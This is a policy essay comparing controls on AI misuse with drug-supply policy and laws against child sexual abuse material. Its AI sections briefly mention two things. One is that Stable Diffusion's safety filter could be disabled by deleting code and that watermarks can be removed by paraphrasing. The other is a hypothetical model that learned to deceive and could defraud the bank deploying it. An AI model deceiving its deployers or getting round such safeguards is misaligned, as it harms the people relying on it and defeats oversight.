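Anderljung and Hazell (2023) take a moderate position in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, preferring these instruments but accepting some limits on the technology. They define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. This excludes accidents and incompetence, such as a recruiter using a biased system without realising it.

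They divide misuse into a chain with three stages, and a government or company can intervene at any of them. Take a campaign that uses AI to flood social media with propaganda:

1. **Capability.** The campaign needs a model that writes the posts and accounts that look genuine. A developer can refuse suspicious requests, and a platform can make fake accounts harder to create by checking identity documents or charging a small fee.
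2. **Harm.** The posts do damage when people read and believe them. The platform can label them, slow their spread or remove them.
3. **Response.** Afterwards, a court can punish the organisers, and officials can change the rules that let the campaign succeed.

The response stage includes learning from near misses. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took them seriously until the student confessed. Partly because of this, the federal government's comment website now makes users prove they are human.

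A measure at one stage can also make a later one work better. If a developer records what its model writes, the model is no less useful to anyone, but the police can use those records to trace a threatening letter to its sender.

The chain does not match the division between supply and demand. Chip export controls and identity checks both act on capability. Prison sentences for users are part of the response. An email filter reduces the harm without restricting the developer or the user.

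### Weighing misuse against good use

Nearly every measure against misuse also blocks some good use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios. In simplified form:

Value ratio = total harm from misuse ÷ total value of good use

Targetedness ratio = share of the harm prevented ÷ share of the good use lost

Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If this ratio is above 1, the measure does more good than damage, before counting its running costs and any loss of privacy.

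Measures later in the chain usually have a better targetedness ratio because whoever applies them knows more. A developer who sees a question about breaking into a network can't easily tell a criminal from a security consultant, but after a break-in, the network's owner knows whether he gave permission. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer measures that reduce the harm or respond to it, where these are good enough. Their shorter piece, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, gives three conditions that strengthen the case for limiting a capability, though it does not require all three: the harm is especially serious, other measures do not work well enough alone, and a targeted limit is available.

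### A mild case: phishing emails

Suppose people use a model to write a million emails a month. A thousand of them are phishing messages that do $50 of harm each on average, and each legitimate email is worth $1 to its sender. The developer could filter what the model writes, or email services could filter the emails their users receive.

The table's error rates for the developer's filter come from an early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, which Anderljung and Hazell cite. The tool caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. These figures are only an illustration, because a phishing filter would have a different task. The rates for the inbox filter are invented.

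| | Filter on the model | Filter at the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails stopped | 26% | 80% |
| Honest emails blocked | 9% | 0.1% |
| Harm prevented | $13,000 | $40,000 |
| Value of honest emails lost | $89,910 | $999 |
| Harm prevented ÷ value lost | 0.14 | 40 |

The developer's filter destroys about seven times as much value as it saves, mainly because legitimate emails outnumber phishing emails by almost a thousand to one. The inbox filter does better because it uses information that the model doesn't have, such as a sender's address that differs by one letter from that of the recipient's boss.

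Under the rule, the developer should not restrict the writing of persuasive emails. It could still log suspicious requests and investigate customers who make them repeatedly, since this has little effect on honest users. The answer might change for attacks on a power grid, many of which could also begin with a single email. Even then, better security at the power company would probably prevent more harm than a filter on the model.

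### A severe case: new toxins

In 2021 two researchers reversed the penalty that MegaSyn, an AI program for drug discovery, normally applies to toxic molecules, and ran the program on a 2015 MacBook. Within hours it had produced more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX.

Measures taken after someone has used an AI program to design a toxic chemical offer little protection. A city cannot filter poison out of its air, and punishment comes after people have died. Anderljung and Hazell therefore support limits on the capability. The program's owner could keep it on its own servers, block highly toxic results, approve exceptions for researchers working on antidotes and keep a log for the police.

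But severe harm does not justify every restriction. Suppose chemists use a program like this a million times a year and each use is worth $100, for a total of $100 million. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses it in an attack that does $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 million. Withdrawing the program would cost at least a hundred times as much as it saved. A filter that blocked one honest request in a thousand and halved the chance of an attack would cost $100,000 and save $500,000. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 50, the expected harm would be $200 million, and even withdrawal could be worthwhile.

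The result depends on a probability that nobody knows. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for catastrophic AI risks because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to work from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help regardless of which forecast is right.

The two camps hold fairly similar views on toxins. MegaSyn's creators built it from public data and software, so a determined attacker could build a similar one. Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on ingredients and on companies that make chemicals to order probably matter even more than controls on the program. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the same kind of screening against biological weapons. These are still supply-side controls, but they restrict the weapon's physical ingredients rather than AI.

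### Finding the user

Penalties, bans and identity checks work only if someone can find the user. Users of closed models usually leave an account, a payment and a record of conversations. Police in the United States and Britain have begun to demand chatbot logs, according to the Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment*.

Account records also weaken the claim that developers lack context. A developer who can't judge intent from one request for a persuasive email can learn a good deal from a thousand requests for emails that each impersonate a different bank. Attackers can spread the work over several accounts and suppliers. Developers could share information to catch them, but this would reduce other users' privacy to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of collecting much more personal information about users because thieves could steal it.

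Open-weight models leave far fewer traces. A person who runs one at home has no account to lose, and nobody else sees the requests. Users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Invisible watermarks can help police trace a model's output, but a second model may remove them from text by paraphrasing it. Enforcement against these users has to wait until they share the output, threaten a victim or try to collect money.

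Deployers are much easier to find, since most banks, schools and police forces can't do their work in secret.

### Acting before the harm

Prosecuting an attacker after an epidemic cannot undo the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for the slow process by which organisations adopt a new technology, and that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run. They object that open models are only months behind, so a restriction would gain only months. Governments should use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

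Use-based controls can take effect early without restricting models. For example, a company that screens DNA orders may stop an attack before anyone falls ill. But this approach needs a capable government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has been poor at the required work, which involves many agencies, steady funding and new laws. Imposing a few limits on AI companies is easier. If the government never builds the defences, the case for relying on them fails in practice, even if it is good in theory.

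The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also rejects the claim that outside controls can keep such systems safe even if the systems' own goals are unsafe. If it is right on both points, new defences may arrive too late, and the danger may come from the systems themselves rather than from their users.

### What deployers know

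Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a model learns during training to deceive people, a bank that later buys it will probably not notice and could not repair it. The model might even defraud the bank, in which case placing a duty on the bank would make little sense.

The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions and report problems back. That works only if the provider has found the weakness and described it honestly. Duties on deployers therefore depend on supply-side duties to test and disclose, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally prefer regulating use, make an exception for transparency. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that deployers often lack independence as well as expertise. An employer has little reason to look hard for faults in a system that saves it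 money, so the essay recommends that outside experts help with the assessment.

Some deployers know a model well because they have altered it. Under the AI Act, a company can take on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes significant changes to one or uses a general-purpose model for a high-risk task. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 1* that ordinary fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further) should not trigger these duties unless it significantly changes the risks, as removing a model's safeguards would.

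Use-based rules can also be more burdensome than rules on developers because they cover many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025. A Texas bill of that year, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and businesses, other than small ones, that used AI in decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

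Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an impact assessment might be reasonable under a narrower bill that covered only the final decision to hire someone or refuse a loan. For frontier risks, they would regulate the developer as a company, for example if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They exclude AI that only screens loans or insurance claims from that proposal.

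## What drug policy shows about cutting supply and reducing demand

Governments have tried for decades to reduce both the supply of illegal drugs and the demand for them. In 1992 the United States spent about $13 billion on the main programmes against cocaine, 93% of it on cutting supply. Rydell and Everingham (1994), in *Controlling Cocaine*, concluded that treating heavy users saved far more per dollar than any effort to cut supply. Their work soon became central to fights in Congress over drug budgets.

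### RAND's cocaine model

Rydell and Everingham worked at RAND, an American research institute. Their model compares four programmes:

- source-country control, which destroys coca crops and seizes cocaine in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia;
- interdiction, which seizes cocaine on its way into the United States;
- domestic enforcement, which seizes drugs and assets inside the country and imprisons dealers;
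- treatment, in clinics or residential centres, of heavy users, meaning people who take cocaine at least once a week.

The supply programmes reduce consumption by raising prices. Dealers have to replace seized shipments and pay their staff more when the risk of arrest rises, and they pass both costs on to customers. In the model, an extra $246 million a year for domestic enforcement raises dealers' costs by about $750 million, or 2% of the $37.6 billion that users spend on cocaine. With a price elasticity of −0.5, a 2% rise in price cuts consumption by 1%.

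*Enforcement or Treatment?* (Rydell, Caulkins and Everingham, 1996) treats enforcement as a kind of tax because the police can only raise the price of cocaine. They cannot create a national shortage, since land, farm labour, smugglers and street dealers are all plentiful.

Treatment reduces consumption directly. To estimate how much, the model follows people in and out of heavy use from year to year:

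Light users next year = (1 − 0.15 − 0.024) × light users + 0.04 × heavy users + new users

Heavy users next year = (1 − 0.04 − 0.02) × heavy users + 0.024 × light users

Each year 15% of light cocaine users quit and 2.4% become heavy users, while only 6% of heavy users cut down or quit. At the end of 1992 there were about 5.6 million light users and 1.7 million heavy users. At these rates, the number of heavy users would rise to 1.73 million a year later. A heavy user takes about eight times as much cocaine as a light user, so heavy users account for roughly 70% of consumption.

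A course of treatment costs $1,740 on average, so $34 million pays for about 19,500 courses. About 80% of patients stay off cocaine during treatment, which lasts 0.3 years on average, and this cuts consumption by 0.6 tonnes. About 13% do not go back to heavy use afterwards, which cuts consumption by another 2.4 tonnes over the next 14 years. The total reduction of 3 tonnes is 1% of what Americans consumed in a year.

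| Programme | Spending in 1992 | Extra cost of a 1% cut in consumption | Savings per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-country control | $0.9 billion | $783 million | $0.15 |
| Interdiction | $1.7 billion | $366 million | $0.32 |
| Domestic enforcement | $9.5 billion | $246 million | $0.52 |
| Treatment of heavy users | $0.9 billion | $34 million | $7.46 |

The savings are reductions in crime and lost productivity. By this measure, every supply programme cost more than it saved. Treatment has a high failure rate, with about three fifths of patients leaving within three months, but it does well in the model because a short stay costs little. Its effect is still limited. Even if every heavy user had received treatment once a year, consumption would not have halved until 2007.

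### What survived the criticism

In 1995 the White House drug director, Lee Brown, cited the RAND results to Congress as evidence for treatment. Supporters of interdiction answered with a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses. It estimated that cutting cocaine use by 1% through interdiction near the producing countries would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The White House drug office asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to assess both studies.

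The Council's committee reported in 1999 that neither study was a sound basis for policy. The defence analysts had assumed that without interdiction the price of cocaine would have fallen along a smooth curve, and they attributed every departure from that curve to interdiction. The committee thought RAND's model was a useful way to think about the market, but the model relied on so many unsupported assumptions that the committee found no "usable empirical findings" in it about which programme was more cost-effective.

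Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham (2000), in *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study*, rejected most of the objections but accepted that two might be right. One was about how dealers pass on higher costs. Suppose a kilogram of cocaine costs $15,000 at the border and $100,000 on the street, and interdiction adds $1,500 to the border price. If dealers pass on only the extra dollars, as RAND assumed, the street price rises by 1.5%. If each dealer adds a fixed percentage to what he paid, the street price rises by 10%. Interdiction would then be nearly seven times as effective, and a 1% cut in consumption would cost roughly $55 million.

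The other objection was to the data on treatment. RAND's estimate that 13% of patients give up heavy use comes from a study of people who had entered treatment, who may be more ready to quit than those who don't enter it.

RAND's ranking would still hold with one of these errors, but not always with two. If treatment had no lasting effect, a 1% cut through treatment would cost about $170 million, still less than the $246 million for domestic enforcement. If demand were five times as responsive to price as RAND assumed, enforcement would cost about $49 million, still more than the $34 million for treatment. But if both were true, enforcement would cost far less than treatment.

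The figure of about $7.50 saved per dollar therefore comes from a model and should not be quoted as a measurement. The reasoning behind it is more reliable. Where the inputs to a product are plentiful, enforcement only raises its price, as a tax would, and a programme aimed at the heaviest users can be good value even if most of them relapse.

### More prisoners, cheaper drugs

*How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) reports that an American cocaine seller in 2005 probably faced more than five times the risk of prison that he would have faced in 1985, yet cocaine cost a quarter as much. This long-run record seems to conflict with RAND's assumption that tougher enforcement makes drugs more expensive.

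Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the research on this question. Prohibition itself keeps prices far above those of a legal market, but they found little evidence that extra arrests, prison terms or seizures raise them further. The studies are few and measure different things, so the case for tougher enforcement is unproven, but the review does not show that tougher enforcement has no effect.

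Prices might also have fallen for other reasons. The National Research Council's *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001) lists several for the 1980s, including more experienced smugglers, higher-yielding crops and teenagers willing to sell drugs for low wages. Prices could have fallen even further without enforcement, but nobody can observe the same decade with less policing to find out.

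Attacking production abroad has another weakness. Caulkins and Reuter note that prices in producing countries are only 1% to 2% of what users in rich countries pay. Even if crop eradication made cocaine five times as expensive in producing countries, the street price would rise by only 4% to 8%, provided that dealers passed on just the added cost. Eradication can also do harm because it often strengthens the bonds between insurgents and local people, as Felbab-Brown (2014) points out in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*.

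Drug users consume less when prices rise. The best estimates available to the Council in 2001 put the price elasticity of cocaine consumption between −0.59 and −2.5, meaning a 10% price rise would cut use by about 6% to 25%. RAND had taken its figure of −0.5, which is in the middle of the usual range for illegal drugs, from research on alcohol and tobacco. Even the weakest of the 2001 estimates, −0.59, contradicts the popular belief that addicts will pay any price. If supply-side control has disappointed, a more likely reason is that enforcement has rarely raised prices for long.

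Caulkins and Reuter think a drug market can settle in either of two stable states, with few users and high prices or with many users and low prices. They suspect that police can keep a small market from becoming large more easily than they can shrink a large one, because in a large market the same number of officers is spread over many more dealers. This is hard to test because there are no data on markets that never formed.

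### Controls on chemical ingredients

The chemicals used to make a drug, called precursors, look like a better target than dealers. Methamphetamine producers, for example, need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, and few firms operate the complex industrial process needed to make either.

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. They found no clear drop in property or violent crime.

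The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions took about eighteen months to get close to their old levels, so the health benefit lasted much longer than the price alone would suggest. It ended when producers found other sources.

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how methamphetamine producers repeatedly switched to ingredients that the law did not yet restrict. In 1988 Congress regulated the precursor chemicals as bulk powder but not in processed forms. In 1993 it restricted tablets containing ephedrine. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 limited sales of other medicines but exempted blister packs, and small laboratories began to buy cold remedies off the shelf.

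Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted these remedies too. Pharmacies had to keep the packs out of reach and limit how much each customer could buy. Most states also made buyers show identification, and many required a logbook. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that had just acted with changes in the rest.

They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But they found no rise in the drug's purity-adjusted price, no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, and no change in arrests. Imports from Mexico rose at around the same time and probably replaced the lost production. The laws had the benefit of fewer fires and less toxic waste from home laboratories, but they did not measurably reduce methamphetamine use.

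In the Czech Republic, where most methamphetamine producers were small, precursor rules also did not suppress the market, and organised crime groups became more involved in it, according to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*.

### A pill that was harder to crush

Supply-side controls can also make a product less dangerous. OxyContin was the most widely abused prescription opioid in the United States, and users often crushed the pills to snort or inject them. *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* explains that the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version in August 2010 that was much harder to crush or dissolve.

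Injecting and snorting became less common. Reports to poison centres and overdose deaths linked to this type of pill also fell, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*. The change worked by the narrow measure of OxyContin misuse, because nobody could replace Purdue's old pill by opening a new laboratory.

But some people who were already addicted probably switched to heroin and later to fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. Both were cheaper, easier to find and more dangerous, according to *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*. Doctors were also prescribing fewer opioids in these years, so it is hard to say how much of the shift the new pill caused.

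### The fall in fentanyl deaths

By 2023 there was considerable evidence that suppliers adapt to almost any control. Then American fentanyl deaths, which had risen more than 25-fold in fifteen years, began to fall, and by the end of 2024 they were down by over a third. Deaths from all opioids fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, and early, partial figures for 2025 show 39,931, according to *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*.

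In January 2026 Kasey Vangelov and colleagues argued in *Science* that a sudden shortage of fentanyl was the main reason, and that Chinese controls on precursors had probably caused it. The co-authors included Caulkins, Pollack and Reuter, whose earlier work had done much to cast doubt on supply-side enforcement.

*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) summarises their data. The average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024, which is consistent with dealers stretching a scarce product. The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. On Reddit, complaints about a "drought" rose sharply in July 2023.

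Mexican gangs make most of the fentanyl sold in the United States, whereas Canadian traffickers largely make their own. Canada has also relied more on public health measures, such as supervised places to take drugs. Yet overdose deaths began to fall in both countries at about the same time. Both countries' suppliers buy precursors from China, so a disruption to that supply would explain both declines, while a crackdown on the Mexican border would explain only the American one.

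China's embassy in Washington told reporters that Chinese authorities had shut down 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). But the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the crackdown in November 2023, some months after deaths had begun to fall. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the paper, suggests that China may have started earlier without announcing it. Felbab-Brown doubts this because relations between the two governments were poor at the time and China would have wanted credit.

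Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the purity data by region. If purity drives deaths, deaths should also have risen while purity was rising:

| | Purity rising, July 2022 to September 2023 | Purity falling, October 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National fentanyl purity | +101.6% | −54.7% |
| Deaths per head, Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
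| Deaths per head, Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| Deaths per head, South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| Deaths per head, West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

In three of the four regions, deaths fell while the drug was apparently getting stronger. Two unrelated series can also look connected if they happen to fall together. Vangelov and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths, where 1 is a perfect match. Dasgupta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between deaths and consumer price inflation, which does not cause overdoses.

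They also found a fault in the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024 the Drug Enforcement Administration told its laboratories to concentrate on large wholesale seizures, which are purer than what users buy, so the apparent peak may be partly due to the sampling.

This weakens the purity evidence more than the case for a shortage. The critics had only 12 to 15 months of data for each period, and they had to compare one national purity figure with deaths in four regions. A bad measure of purity can hide a real effect or create a false one. Deaths fell by 44% to 49% in every region, which is consistent with a national shortage but also with a national change in behaviour.

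Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, used fentanyl's share of all drug seizures instead of its purity. The share fell from 28.8% to 23.2%, and they could link this to only 9.2% of the decline in deaths. However, their data count a seizure the same whether the powder is strong or weak, so they don't capture dilution. Their method also removes changes common to all states in a given month, so a shortage that hit every state at once would be hard to detect.

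A fentanyl shortage probably saved many lives from 2023, but its share of the decline in opioid overdose deaths is unknown, and China's part in the shortage is plausible but unproven. Driscoll (2026), in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, notes that the decline has lasted longer than experts expected, even though producers could turn to other chemicals. The Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity, points out that Vangelov and colleagues cannot explain why the effect has not worn off.

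### Treating and deterring users

Some of the fall in deaths may have come from the demand side. The number of Americans with an opioid addiction had already dropped from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, according to *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*. One reason may be that doctors prescribed fewer opioids, so fewer people became addicted. If so, a supply-side control that drove some existing addicts to heroin also reduced demand years later by keeping other people from starting. Many users have also changed how they take drugs. Dasgupta and colleagues mention smaller doses, test strips and a shift from injecting to smoking.

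The largest experiment on reducing opioid deaths was disappointing. The HEALing Communities Study assigned 67 communities in four states, with 8.2 million people, at random either to receive extra help at once or to wait. Each community in the first group had to adopt measures of five kinds, which *Implementation of mobile medical units for naloxone distribution and MOUD linkage* lists:

- handing out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses;
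- offering more treatment with methadone or buprenorphine, which replace illegal opioids;
- helping people to start this treatment;
- helping them to stay in it;
- prescribing and dispensing opioids more safely.

The two groups of communities began with almost identical death rates, 44.8 and 44.9 per 100,000 adults. The communities that received help chose 806 measures and carried out 615 of them, according to *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths*. The $344 million study found no significant reduction in opioid deaths.

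The result is consistent with treatment helping the people who get it. The communities that waited still had their usual clinics and naloxone, so the trial tested only the effect of additional efforts. Some of the measures also didn't target demand, since naloxone keeps users alive without changing how much they take. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a method that helps patients will also lower a county's death rate within a year or two.

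Research on individual patients is more encouraging. In the study RAND relied on, 73% of cocaine users in outpatient programmes and 99% of those in residential ones stopped using the drug during treatment. Rydell and colleagues cite earlier work that found treatment worth its cost. Firm proof is harder to get, partly because researchers are reluctant to deny addicts treatment to create a control group.

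There is less evidence on penalties for users, although the National Research Council counted nearly a million arrests a year in the United States for possession or use of small amounts of drugs. In 2001 the council wrote that "we know very little about the effectiveness" of the many kinds of enforcement, and it called for research on whether penalties for users deter anyone. The federal government was then spending less than $1 on studying enforcement for every $100 it spent on enforcement, according to the National Academies' *Data Sorely Lacking on Effectiveness of Nation's Drug-Enforcement Programs* (2001).

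Arrest also tends to be a mild penalty. Caulkins and Reuter describe a study of marijuana possession in three Maryland counties in which no one arrested was sentenced to jail, though a third spent at least a night there before trial. The evidence on users is therefore a poor guide to what a likely and serious penalty would do.

### When a supply cut lasts

The cases differ in how easily producers or users could get round the control:

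| Measure | Way round it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing cocaine and jailing dealers | New dealers and shipments | Lower prices over the long run |
| Disrupting methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | Other sources of the same chemicals | Large benefits that faded within about eighteen months |
| Restricting cold remedies, 2004 to 2006 | Imports from Mexico | Fewer laboratories, no measured change in use |
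| Making OxyContin hard to crush, 2010 | Heroin, then fentanyl | Less OxyContin misuse, probably more heroin use |
| Restricting fentanyl precursors, from 2023 | Possibly other chemicals, or suppliers in India | Deaths still falling in 2025, cause disputed |

A supply cut seems likely to last if the product depends on few sources, producers cannot easily replace what those sources provide, and users have no close substitute. The cut can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. Methamphetamine producers depended on a handful of chemical factories, but they could get the same ingredient in another form. Purdue's customers could buy heroin, even though the company had full control of its pill.

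Fentanyl comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but suppliers may still find new ingredients. Australia had a similar episode in the early 2000s, when a heroin shortage led to a 60% fall in opioid deaths, according to Petrova. The conditions are a reasonable reading of very few cases and have not been tested as a general rule. They also depend on governments, and Vangelov and colleagues warn that few countries have the regulatory capacity to control precursors on a large scale.

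### From drugs to AI

Several of these lessons apply to AI. Closing one company that sells access to a harmful tool is much like arresting one drug dealer, in that customers hardly notice if others can set up cheaply. Just as coca makes up only a small share of the price of cocaine, one fake image needs so little computing that even a large rise in the price of compute would barely change its cost. Training a frontier model is different because the chips it needs are far harder to replace than cocaine smugglers are.

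The OxyContin episode shows the risk of substitution. If a developer makes a closed model refuse harmful requests, some users will move to a published model that has no safeguards and keeps no records. The developer may then see less harm from its own model while total harm stays the same or becomes harder to trace.

Drug producers need fresh chemicals for every batch, so a precursor shortage soon reduces street supply. Once a developer has published a model, however, people can keep copying it. A government then cannot expect even the eighteen months of relief that followed the 1995 disruption, unless it can restrict the chips needed to run the copies. Caulkins and Reuter's argument for acting before a mass market forms is therefore stronger for AI than for drugs, and the best time to restrict a dangerous model is before its release.

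The case for treating drug users applies poorly to AI, because most people who misuse AI are not addicted to it. A few heavy users may still do most of the damage, as they do with cocaine, in which case banning their accounts could be cost-effective. But RAND's treatment figures depend on some patients staying off the drug for years, and a banned user can open another account the same day.

Estimates of how drug use responds to price don't transfer to AI misuse. Casual misuse is easier to discourage because it doesn't involve addiction. A bored teenager who wants to make fake images faces no withdrawal and may give up at a small obstacle. A fraudster isn't addicted either, but he is motivated by profit and may be less sensitive to price than a cocaine user.

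Drug users also have a reason to be careful that most AI offenders lack. Part of the recent fall in overdose deaths probably came from users changing their habits for fear of dying. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate faces very little risk unless a school, a court or the tool's supplier creates it.

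## Deterring people who look for child sexual abuse material

Governments have little hope of cutting off the supply of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images or video of the sexual abuse of children. They therefore also try to deter people from looking for it, by making possession a crime and by tracing buyers. Search engines and pornography sites have added a milder deterrent, a warning shown to people who search for it. These measures are relevant to AI because a published model, like CSAM, is a file that anyone can copy.

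### Free copies and scattered suppliers

In the drug cases, supply cuts seemed to last where a product came from a few sources that producers could not easily replace. CSAM has no such sources. People share it on social media, messaging services, file-sharing networks, legal pornography sites and the dark web, which is reached through anonymizing software such as Tor. According to *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), the CyberTipline, the American reporting service for suspected CSAM, received over 20 million reports in 2024, involving practically every country. The total includes duplicates and false alarms, and it misses material hidden with encryption or on the dark web.

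Much of this trade involves no money. People swap files or give them away, so the police have no income to seize and no price to push up. Price, effort and the expected penalty can all deter a user, but in these cases a government can raise only the last two. Closing a site adds some effort, but the same files remain available elsewhere.

Internet companies restrict supply. Many use hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file and compares it with a list of known illegal images. Participating services can then remove copies of those images, but the method misses new images because they are not on the list. Google also filters its search results.

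These measures probably also reduce demand. Umbach and colleagues point out that most offenders who answer surveys say they first came across CSAM by accident on the open web. Keeping it off ordinary websites may stop some people from starting to look for it, much as more careful prescribing may have kept some patients from becoming addicted to opioids.

### The theory behind possession laws

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a man for keeping obscene films in his own home. It later treated CSAM differently, as Judge Lee recounts in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling on AI-made images. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale of CSAM even when it was not legally obscene, partly because sales give people a financial motive to produce more.

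*Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended this reasoning to private possession. The police had found four illegal photographs in Osborne's home, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. The justices disagreed, writing that Ohio "hopes to destroy a market for the exploitative use of children", not to control what Osborne thought. They found it reasonable for Ohio to expect that punishing people who possess and view the material would reduce demand for it and give producers less reason to abuse children to make it. They did not require proof that the law had this effect.

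The theory is ordinary economics when people pay for the images. It is weaker when they don't, because someone who abuses a child for his own reasons and gives the images away loses no income when demand falls. Possession laws may still reduce production if some offenders make new images to trade. The Court also gave a reason that doesn't depend on the market, which is that the images are a permanent record of the abuse and their circulation harms the child again. A law that deters even one person from looking at them therefore does some good, even if production stays the same.

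### Images made without a real child

In 1996 Congress extended the ban to computer-made images that appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because making such images harmed no child and the ban also covered material that was not obscene.

The government had argued that it needed to ban virtual images to eliminate the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible. It reasoned that if customers could not tell the two apart, the virtual images would drive out the real ones, since few producers would risk prison for abusing a child when a computer could make a substitute.

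This claim about substitution could be wrong. Some people may want images of real abuse because it is real, and others may start with artificial images and move on to real ones. The Court said the government had shown only a remote connection between virtual images and later abuse, but it did not settle the matter with data and left room for better evidence.

Congress replaced the law in 2003 with one that covers obscene images of minors, whether or not the child exists. Steven Anderegg's case tested how far that law applies inside the home. Prosecutors say he installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop, used it to make hundreds of illegal images and sent some to a child on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

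On 25 August 2026 the appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. The government had conceded that the images showed no real child, but argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real CSAM and make real cases harder to prove. The judges said that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002 and that a lower court had to follow that ruling, despite their misgivings about how far the technology had advanced.

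American law on possession at home now looks roughly like this:

| Material | Can the government punish possession at home? |
|---|---|
| Obscene films of adults | No (*Stanley*) |
| Images of a real child's abuse | Yes (*Osborne*) |
| Virtual images that are not obscene | No (*Free Speech Coalition*) |
| Virtual images that are obscene | Not on the facts of *Anderegg*, in the Seventh Circuit |
| Ordinary photographs of a real child, altered to look sexual | Banned by Congress; the Supreme Court did not rule on this in 2002 |

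*Anderegg* leaves the production, distribution and transfer charges in place and gives nobody a right to buy or send such images. A person who has AI-made images at home has often made them himself, so prosecutors may be able to charge production instead of possession in many of these cases. But the appeals court did not consider whether the production charge is constitutional.

Two of the three judges said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. The ruling still stood in November, when *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

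### Buyers who leave a payment trail

A possession law deters people only if they think they might be caught. Those who pay are easier to catch than those who swap files, as a police operation in March 2026 showed. German authorities led it with support from Europol, the European Union's police agency, and forces in 23 countries took part. The investigation of one dark web platform began in 2021 and found that its operator ran more than 373,000 sites. *Operation Alice Exposes Fraudulent CSAM Platform* (Riehle, 2026) reports that over 90,000 of these advertised CSAM, sold in "packages" to customers who registered with an email address and paid in Bitcoin, which records every payment in a public ledger.

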